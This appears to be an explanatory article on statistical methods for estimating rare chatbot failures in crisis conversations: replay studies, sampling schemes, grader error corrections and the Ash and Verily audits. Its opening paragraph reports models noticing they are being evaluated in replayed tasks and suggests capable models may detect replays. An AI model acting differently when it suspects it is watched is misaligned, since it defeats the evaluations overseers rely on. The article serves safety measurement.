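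In the newer coding simulations, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding the tasks where either model showed such awareness hardly changed the comparison between them. Replaying a chat is also much simpler than replaying a coding task, which needs simulated tools and files. Still, more capable models may get better at noticing that a conversation is a replay.

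### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection that McBain and colleagues used to count mental health conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll, two of the OpenAI researchers behind the simulation study, test how well this works. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in production.

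The WildChat forecasts were more accurate than one might expect, given that the conversations were two to three years old. When Williams and colleagues ran the same test on three of the models, these forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was far worse for failures that involve tools or long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

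Crisis conversations don't have that problem, and a grader can judge disallowed content without the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't get. But failures are rare. At GPT-5.4's production rate, 100,000 replies would contain about four self-harm failures. That is too few for an auditor to detect a 33% improvement, though they might notice if a model were ten times worse.

WildChat's conversations are also short. About two thirds of those in the sample have only one or two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. They can't show much about delusions or dependence that build up over hundreds of turns. They probably underrepresent people in crisis too.

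Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using a GPT-5.4 grader to look for any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, and their ranking was nearly identical in both tests. This is encouraging for general comparisons between companies. But a model with 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies would be expected to produce only about 0.4 in 10,000, so a model could rank first in a test that included no dangerous replies about suicide.

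An auditor interested in crises could instead search WildChat's roughly one million conversations for those involving a crisis and replay only those. This would give a failure rate per crisis conversation, which outsiders could compare across companies using a single published standard. To convert it into a rate for all ChatGPT conversations, they would still need OpenAI to report how common each kind of crisis conversation is.

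## Estimating failure rates too small to sample directly

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to grade a random sample of turns and calculate the fraction that failed. But when a model fails on only a few turns per 100,000, a sample of ordinary size may contain no failures.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a developer grades *n* random turns and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the turns are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

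(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a developer that finds no failures in n turns can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 turns, that bound is about 30 per 100,000, which is eight times GPT-5.4's observed rate of self-harm failures. Lowering the bound to 1 per 100,000 takes 300,000 turns without a failure.

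The rule also helps interpret reported scores of zero. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Opus 4.1 refused none of the benign requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of them. If each model received 4,000 requests, the upper bound for Opus 4.1 is 3/4,000, which is also 0.075%. The test therefore gives little reason to think the two models differ.

To compare two models, a developer needs enough turns to tell their rates apart. For rare failures, the number of turns per model is approximately

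*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Williams and colleagues observed 5.5 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. Telling those rates apart takes 7.85 × 0.000092 / 0.000018², or about 2.2 million turns per model. The table applies the same formula to other reductions from 5.5 per 100,000.

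| True reduction | Turns needed per model | Expected failures, old model and new |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 270,000 | 15 and 3 |
| 50% | 860,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 33% (5.5 to 3.7) | 2.2 million | 123 and 82 |
| 10% | 27 million | 1,490 and 1,340 |

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures found. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth the rate takes 10 million samples, which would contain about 100 failures.

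They call sampling on this scale infeasible, which is true for most outside researchers, but for a large developer it is mainly a question of cost. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so 2.2 million turns is just over a minute of traffic. But a capable grader has to read every turn, and testing a new model before release also means generating its reply to each one.

### Two-phase sampling

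Nearly all of that grading covers conversations unrelated to a crisis. OpenAI estimates that 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If every self-harm failure is a reply to one of those messages, rates of 5.5 and 3.7 per 100,000 turns mean that the models fail on 11% and 7.4% of them. A developer who can find such messages needs only about 1,000 per model to tell these two percentages apart.

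Two-phase sampling is a way to look for rare failures without carefully grading every turn. A simple detector screens all the traffic, then a more careful grader reviews a large share of the flagged turns and a small share of the rest. Each failure the grader finds is weighted by the inverse of the probability that its turn was selected for review. The numbers below are for an invented example with 10 million turns and 500 failures, a true rate of 5 per 100,000.

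| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Failures (unknown to the developer) | 400 | 100 |
| Turns reviewed | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each failure found | 2 | 999 |
| Expected number of failures found | 200 | 0.1 |

About 90% of the time, the grader finds no failures among the unflagged turns, and the estimate is 200 × 2 = 400 failures, or 4 per 100,000, which is a little too low. About 9% of the time, the grader finds exactly one, which adds 999 to the total and raises the estimate to 14 per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many runs, but in this example any single run is likely to miss it.

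A narrow margin of error would be wrong for the lower estimate, even though it rests on 200 failures, because most of the uncertainty comes from failures the detector may have missed. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 10,000 unflagged turns still allows a rate as high as 30 per 100,000 among such turns, so the overall rate could be as high as about 34 per 100,000.

The detector's misses also limit how many reviews two-phase sampling saves. If the detector misses a fifth of all failures, the method needs at least about a fifth as many reviews as plain sampling for the same precision. In the example, 15,000 reviews give about the same precision as 50,000 random ones. A detector that missed only 1% of failures could reduce the number of reviews by up to a factor of 100.

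The detector may catch a smaller share of failures than of crisis messages, and the estimate depends on the share of failures. A hint of suicidal thinking that is too subtle for the detector may also be too subtle for the chatbot, so the chatbot could reply badly more often to the messages the detector misses. One remedy is to review more of the turns that scored just below the detector's threshold, so that a failure found there might count for 20 turns instead of 999. This doesn't help with messages that the detector scores as completely ordinary.

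### Rare situations and rare replies

A failure can be rare because the situation is rare, or because the model, whose replies are partly random, seldom responds badly to it.

Failures in crisis conversations can be rare in two ways. Suppose a model fails on 8% of the messages that show signs of suicidal thinking. It might always fail on the same 8% and never on the rest, or it might have an 8% chance of failing on each message.

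There is evidence of both patterns in other subjects. Kim and colleagues generated many variants of the same math word problems and found that failures were heavily concentrated in certain variants. On one problem, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same 313 harmful requests to models repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 varied replies to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A test with one reply per request would have missed most of those requests.

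### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by drawing samples from a distribution *q* in which failures are frequent, then correcting for the difference between *q* and the real distribution *p*. Each failure *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a message once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives the same reply once in 10. Each dangerous reply from the altered version has a weight of 1/1,000, because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give it. In 500 replies from the altered version, the evaluator would find about 50 dangerous ones. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably give no dangerous replies in 500 tries.

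The method can give a wrong estimate when failures take several forms. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind of dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, but the altered version gives it only once in 100,000. The evaluator will almost certainly not see this second kind in 500 replies, and will estimate half the true rate. If it turns up once, its weight of 10 makes the estimate about 100 times too high. A lone unflagged failure causes the same problem in two-phase sampling.

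Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to rare situations. They estimated how often a random input would make a tiny language model produce one particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

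Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the token, was the most accurate method. Activation extrapolation fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extended it to values too rare to observe. It was less accurate but still beat plain sampling. The main weakness of importance sampling here was that the search sometimes found no input that produced the token, so the estimate was zero.

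Kim and colleagues used a method that learns which inputs cause failures and then samples more of them. On one math problem, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision. But the method can't start learning until it has found some failures, and Kim and colleagues left out problems on which a model failed too rarely to measure.

Both studies could calculate the weights because the researchers had defined the input distribution themselves. But nobody can calculate the probability that a real user will send a particular message about suicide. Two-phase sampling doesn't need that probability, because its weights depend only on how many turns the developer chose to review.

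Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often models write rare harmful replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a "steering" vector to its internal activity, which made harmful replies more likely. They then sampled replies from the unsafe version and used the models' probabilities to weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

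They checked their estimates against 10,000 directly sampled replies per request, which can't confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. Some of their most striking results are in that range. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer one request about spreading xenophobia harmfully about once in 8 million tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. Even if the lower estimate is off by a factor of a hundred, the gap is large enough to show that an accurate rate for one wording can be a very poor guide to the rate for another.

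### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address both kinds of rarity. They estimate the probability of a bad reply to each query in a small test set, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

One method converts each query's probability of a bad reply, *p*, into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

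For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third each time the share of queries falls by a factor of ten. The riskiest 0.01% would then have at least a 0.2% chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest 0.001%, or one query in 100,000, at least a 1.7% chance. A developer could therefore predict a fairly serious risk without having seen one bad reply in the test.

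Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ten.

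A tenfold margin of error is too wide to distinguish 5.5 from 3.7 per 100,000, but it could still be enough to decide whether a severe failure is likely to occur at all after release. The forecast depends heavily on which ten queries happen to be the worst, and it assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. If the test includes no one in a manic episode, for instance, the worst ten queries may provide no information about how the model responds to mania.

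### Splitting a rare event into steps

An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be broken into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before. Estimating those four probabilities takes far fewer samples than sampling until the whole event happens. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how often prompts produce extremely long or repetitive replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those whose replies come closest to the target behavior, varies them, and repeats.

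This method needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can run it on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers describe the resulting probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to rare replies. The model begins many replies to the same prompt, each with an equal weight. At regular points, the method groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It copies some replies in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some in the crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of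 the failed replies.

The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the replies, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and about 1.2 in 100,000 continuations were toxic. With the best grouping, the method was about as precise as a plain sample twice the size. Grouping the continuations only by how toxic they were so far made the method less precise than plain sampling. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied from run to run by more than the rate itself.

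The more useful advantage of weighted ensemble sampling may be that the same replies can be reused if the definition of a failure changes. Developers often revise their standards for crisis conversations. Liu and colleagues tested this by broadening their definition of toxicity until about 6.6 times as many replies met it. With the old samples, two methods based on altered models underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because they had concentrated on replies that met the old definition. Weighted ensemble sampling was off by 1% to 14%, depending on the grouping.

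### Running a safety update in reverse

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) covers the case where a developer has models from before and after a safety update, and both rarely fail. The update changed the probability of each possible next token. ALE reverses that change and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common enough to count.

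ALE then uses the token probabilities of the failures it has found to calculate how quickly failures become rarer as it moves back toward the real models. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line, and extends that line to estimate the failure rate before and after the update.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of one open model, Qwen3-8B, that sometimes wrote insecure code. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each pair of models required 1,024 graded replies, plus a larger number that needed no grading. Two of the largest errors, on longer pieces of code, were too low by a factor of about eight and too high by a factor of about five. Such errors can arise because the true relationship curves away from the straight line.

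Importance-sampling estimates calculated from the same replies were sometimes badly wrong. On one task, none of the failures found by direct counting had appeared among the exaggerated model's failures, and the importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. On another, a single rare failure dominated the estimate and made it 11 times too high. ALE's estimates for those two tasks were within about 30% of the direct counts.

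ALE is suited to estimating how much an update reduced failures, the question raised by OpenAI's October 2025 announcement. It works only if the update affected the failure being studied, and the evidence so far comes from fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### How to score the estimates

Choosing among these methods requires a way to score their errors. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are both off by a factor of ten, but squared error penalizes the overestimate 100 times as heavily as the underestimate. Wu and Hilton used a score that penalizes the underestimate nearly five times as heavily as the overestimate and gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty.

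*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu used it to compare several methods on Wu and Hilton's tiny models. When the score penalized both kinds of error about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates more, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation beat splitting because it tends to overestimate.

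For crisis conversations, it seems reasonable to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, since underestimates could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Overestimates also cause problems, such as delaying a safer model or making replies needlessly cautious. A developer should choose the penalty before seeing which method it favors.

Calculating any such score also requires knowing the true rate. Parulekar and Liu could get it from Wu and Hilton's billions of runs, but no one has an equivalent for conversations about suicide. A developer could check a method on failures common enough to count directly, but would then have to assume it works as well on rarer ones.

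### Applying the methods to crisis conversations

None of these methods has a published test on mental health conversations in the studies described here.

| Method | What is rare | What it needs | Rarest rates tested | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | Situations | A known distribution of inputs | 1 in a billion (tiny models); about 1 in 10,000 (larger ones) | Single tokens; math problems |
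| Importance sampling with a steered model | Replies | The model's weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Harmful requests; sycophancy; false statements |
| Extrapolation from the worst queries | Both | Many replies per query, or token probabilities | Up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test | Dangerous substances; power-seeking and similar choices |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Replies | Control over how the model generates replies | About 1 in 100,000 | Toxic stories; harmful requests |
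| ALE | Replies | Token probabilities from two versions of a model | A few in 100,000 | Insecure code |

Of these, Angell and colleagues' test of sycophancy, which is related to the reinforcement of delusions, comes closest. It used 20 leading questions and two fairly small models, and every conversation ended after the model's first reply. They point out that extending the method to longer conversations would require simulating the user's response to each reply. Estimates for crisis conversations would then depend on simulated users, whose realism clinicians rated as middling in the VERA-MH study.

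Several of these methods also require the model's weights. Outsiders can't get the weights of ChatGPT or Claude, so they could use those methods only on open models. The companies could use them on their own models.

A simpler option is to find real crisis messages by two-phase sampling and have the model write many replies to each. How much this helps depends on whether failures occur by chance across all messages or are tied to particular ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 crisis messages, and the model fails on 8% of replies overall. With one reply per message, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%. If every message has the same 8% chance of a bad reply, writing 100 replies to each narrows the interval to between 7.8% and 8.2%. If the model always fails on 80 of the messages and never on the rest, the extra replies don't narrow the interval, and the developer needs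 more messages.

The developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by having the model reply again to the messages on which it failed. It would fail again about 8% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

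## Errors by graders and detectors when true cases are rare

The sampling methods in the previous section give an accurate failure rate only if the grader judges each reply correctly. Suppose a model produces 5 true failures per 100,000 turns, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Those would be excellent scores on a test in which half the replies were failures, but in ordinary traffic about 96% of this grader's flags would be false alarms.

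| Per 100,000 turns | Before an update | After true failures halve |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 5 | 2.5 |
| True failures flagged | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 100 | 100 |
| All flags | 104.5 | 102.25 |
| Share of flags that are true failures (PPV) | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The update halves the true failures but lowers the number of flags by only about 2%. A developer that counted every flag as a failure would overstate the original failure rate 21-fold and hardly notice the improvement.

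The same developer could also report an improvement that never happened. Suppose a different update prevents no failures but changes the style of the replies, so the grader wrongly flags 50 in 100,000 instead of 100. The number of flags then falls by 48%.

Graders can do much better than this on ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with a crisis. Williams and colleagues reported 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. Even if all of those were false alarms, their grader's specificity would be at least 99.996%. But at such low rates, a few false alarms can distort a comparison between models. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 turns per 100,000 for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the reported fall from 5.5 to 3.7 would be a true fall from 3.5 to 1.7, which is a 51% reduction instead of 33%.

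Grading only crisis turns makes the problem smaller. Suppose a developer can pick out the 50 crisis turns in every 100,000, and 5 of them are failures. Borderline replies are probably more common among these turns, so assume the grader's specificity drops to 95%. It then flags 4.5 true failures and about 2 acceptable replies. If the true failures halve, flags fall by 31%, which still understates the improvement but would be easy to notice.

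OpenAI's 65% to 80% reduction also refers to sensitive conversations, so false alarms probably didn't obscure it. If the grader's false alarm rate stayed the same, the true reduction was larger than the reported one. But if training on OpenAI's own guides made acceptable replies easier for a grader to recognize, some of the reported reduction could come from fewer false alarms.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

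A developer that knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct for its errors. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator mainly adjusts for missed cases. In the first example, this gives (0.001045 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 5 per 100,000, which is the true rate.

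The formula is unreliable when the developer isn't sure of the specificity. The next table uses the same 104.5 flags per 100,000 turns and changes only the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 61 |
| 99.91% | 16 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 5 |
| 99.89% | −6 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point either triples the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity change it much less. If the developer assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 5.6.

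Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI graders and show how to calculate its margin of error. The developer estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of replies that people have also labeled. If the grader has read so many turns that sampling error in the flagged rate is negligible, the variance of the corrected rate *θ* is approximately

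[(1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *q*₀ is the specificity, *q*₁ is the sensitivity, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failed replies in the calibration set. When failures are rare, *θ*² is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity.

Suppose the calibration set contains 10,000 acceptable replies and 100 failures. In the first example, uncertainty about sensitivity contributes a standard error of 0.2 per 100,000 turns, and uncertainty about specificity contributes 35, which is seven times the rate the developer wants to measure. Reducing the specificity contribution to 0.5 would take about 49 million human-labeled replies. A random sample of that size would contain about 2,500 failures, so the developer could count them without the grader.

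Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected AI grader gives a more precise estimate than a direct count using the same number of human labels. In this example, the corrected estimate has about 25 times the variance of the direct count. The grader would have to raise fewer than about 4 false alarms per 100,000 turns for the corrected estimate to be more precise. The problem also occurs outside rare failures. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on comparisons between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

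### Getting more from human labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine an AI grader with human labels. The developer has both the grader and people label a random sample of turns, then measures how much higher the failure rate is in the grader's labels than in the human ones. The developer subtracts that difference from the grader's failure rate on all the traffic. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A refined version also chooses how much weight to give the grader.

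The refinement helps very little in the first example, because a grader whose flags are nearly all false alarms adds little to a random sample of human labels. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the best weight for the grader is about 0.04, which reduces the variance by only 4% compared with ignoring the grader.

The same grader is much more useful for deciding what people should read. In a million turns, it would flag about 1,045. People who read all of those would find about 45 of the 50 true failures, but they would probably find none in 1,045 random turns. If they judge correctly, this two-phase sampling removes the false alarms, but it leaves uncertainty about the failures the grader missed.

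The accuracy of each correction depends on how the developer assembled the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the traffic, as they would be in a hard set. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids that bias, but only if the grader is equally accurate on the calibration set and the traffic. That is a strong assumption, since an acceptable reply to a suicidal user is presumably much harder to grade than an acceptable recipe.

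Pinterest has a similar problem when it measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run there daily for over a year. They calculate that if 0.1% of views violate a policy, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore write the AI labeler's instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

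Some of Pinterest's other practices would suit a chatbot developer. Dobi and colleagues estimate the labeler's errors from a random part of the same daily sample, because a convenient test set can misstate them. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the first example, the false alarm rate is 96% of the measured rate. They also don't trust sudden increases until they have rerun the labeler and experts have checked the detections that affect the estimate most. Experts usually find that the false alarms are borderline content, so even those carry some information.

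When failures are common and the grader misses most of them, its count is too low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge of agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. On one set, the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a failure rate from that result. A developer whose grader finds no failures in crisis conversations therefore needs separate evidence that the grader can recognize such failures.

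When comparing two models, a developer might reduce labeling by measuring a grader's accuracy on only one model's replies and using the result to correct both models' scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse the result. In a test on biology questions, an AI judge graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same calibration could rank the worse model higher with high confidence.

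The update that changed only the style of the replies would cause the same problem. If the developer corrected the new model's flags with the old model's specificity, the estimate would be −51 failures per 100,000 turns. The developer would notice this error because a failure rate can't be negative, but a smaller change in specificity could produce a false improvement that looks plausible.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model as a check on whether to trust a correction. When failures are rare, a grader can score well on this check even though nearly all its flags are wrong, as the grader in the first example does. It scores 0.899 out of 1, well above any of the judges in Fiedler's main case study.

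### OpenAI's footnote on precision and recall

Detectors, which look for people in crisis rather than bad replies, have the same problem. In a footnote, OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease and accepts lower precision (PPV) in exchange for useful recall (sensitivity).

Missed cases and false alarms could both change OpenAI's prevalence estimates considerably. Suppose the detector flagged 0.05% of messages for suicidal thinking, and OpenAI published that share without correcting it. If the detector had 80% sensitivity and wrongly flagged 1 message in 10,000, the two errors would cancel out and the true share would also be 0.05%. With the same sensitivity but 4 false alarms per 10,000, the true share would be about 0.01%. With 50% sensitivity and no false alarms, it would be 0.10%.

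A detector's false alarms affect a reported reduction in the failure rate less than a grader's do. If half of the conversations a detector flags aren't crises, and the model never fails in those, the failure rate per flagged conversation is half what it should be both before and after an update, so the relative reduction stays the same. Missed conversations are a greater concern, because a developer can't tell whether the model improved in conversations the detector never found.

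### The Verily filter

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a crisis detector made by Verily, a health technology company. Verily funded the study, and eight of the nine authors report working for the company and owning equity in it. The detector is a language model with detailed instructions for deciding whether a message shows a crisis and, if so, which kind.

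The researchers used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half were crisis messages, covering suicide, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse, abuse, neglect, violence toward others and combinations of these. The other half were everyday health messages on topics such as appointments, insurance and picking up medication. Two clinicians labeled them all and agreed almost perfectly. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 others, for a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%.

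This was an easy test in some ways. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and a question about insurance is easy to tell from a suicidal message. The researchers also tried the filter on 794 messages about mental health from a public dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, again half of them crises. Sensitivity was nearly as high, at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. The non-crisis messages in this set were probably closer in subject to the crises, and so harder to tell from them.

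Nelson and colleagues projected the filter's PPV for several base rates. The last row of the table extends their calculation to a base rate of 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking.

| Share of messages that are crises | PPV with the accuracy on Verily's messages | PPV with the accuracy on NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in both tests) | 99% | 88% |
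| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3.4% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 0.35% |

At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 1 flag in 17 (6%) would be a real crisis with the first specificity, and about 1 in 290 with the second. The 6% is uncertain because it depends on only 7 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for specificity gives a range of 3% to 11%.

A specificity measured on one set of messages may not hold on another, so none of these figures is a forecast for ChatGPT. Most of ChatGPT's messages have no connection with mental health, so a filter might raise fewer false alarms there than in either test. Verily's filter also looks for other kinds of crisis besides suicide, so the relevant base rate would be higher than 0.05%.

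The study also tested OpenAI's general moderation model. On Verily's messages, it caught only 42% of the crises but raised one false alarm. Its projected PPV at a base rate of 2% was therefore 90%, higher than the Verily filter's 72%. A detector that misses most crises can thus be correct more often when it flags a message than one that misses almost none. But on NVIDIA's messages, the moderation model's specificity fell to 90% and its advantage nearly disappeared.

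Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms when true cases are rare, so a person should review the flags.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

The Ash study is more informative about deployment because Stamatis and colleagues used real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can point users to crisis resources such as a helpline, and a separate classifier reads users' messages and can display a banner with similar resources. The researchers looked for conversations in which a user showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and neither safeguard provided resources.

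An AI judge read 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, four times each. When it flagged a conversation that the safety classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four passes triggered a review. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could review, so in December the researchers required three flags.

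| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had already detected | 300 | 156 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed suicidal thinking or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no helpline. In the third, it calmed the user but offered no resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user left positive feedback saying the urge had passed. All three count as failures under the study's standard, but it's far from clear that all three did harm.

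Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Clinicians found no suicidal thinking or self-harm in 264 of them. Without those, the rate is at least 3 in 536, or 0.56%. Nobody checked whether some of the classifier's 456 detections were also false alarms. If some were, the rate would be higher. Out of all 20,000 conversations, the rate is 0.015%.

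These rates include only failures that the judge flagged. The clinicians' blind review of 600 random conversations could reveal failures the judge missed, but the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all 6 at-risk conversations they found. With no failures among the 600 conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/600, or 0.50% of all conversations.

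That bound covers all conversations, but only about 1% of them involved any risk. If Ash failed in 0.50% of all conversations, it would have failed about half of the at-risk users. Calculating directly from the 6 cases gives an upper bound of 39% of at-risk conversations. The true rate is probably much lower, since the judge's flags uncovered only three failures in 20,000 conversations, but the random sample is too small to establish that by itself.

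The researchers also used the sample to test the judge, counting a conversation as flagged if at least three of the judge's four passes flagged it. The judge flagged 11 of the 600 conversations, including all 6 real cases, so its PPV was 55%. Its specificity was 99.2%, nearly the same as the Verily filter's on its own messages. The PPV was much higher than 6% mainly because about 1% of Ash conversations involved risk, compared with the 0.05% assumed for ChatGPT messages.

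The judge's sensitivity was 100%, but with only 6 cases the confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues use the lower end to estimate that there could have been 5 or 6 failures in the 20,000 conversations instead of 3. This assumes the judge is as likely to detect a failure as any other case. If the chatbot and the judge both tend to miss the same subtle hints, there could be more failures than that.

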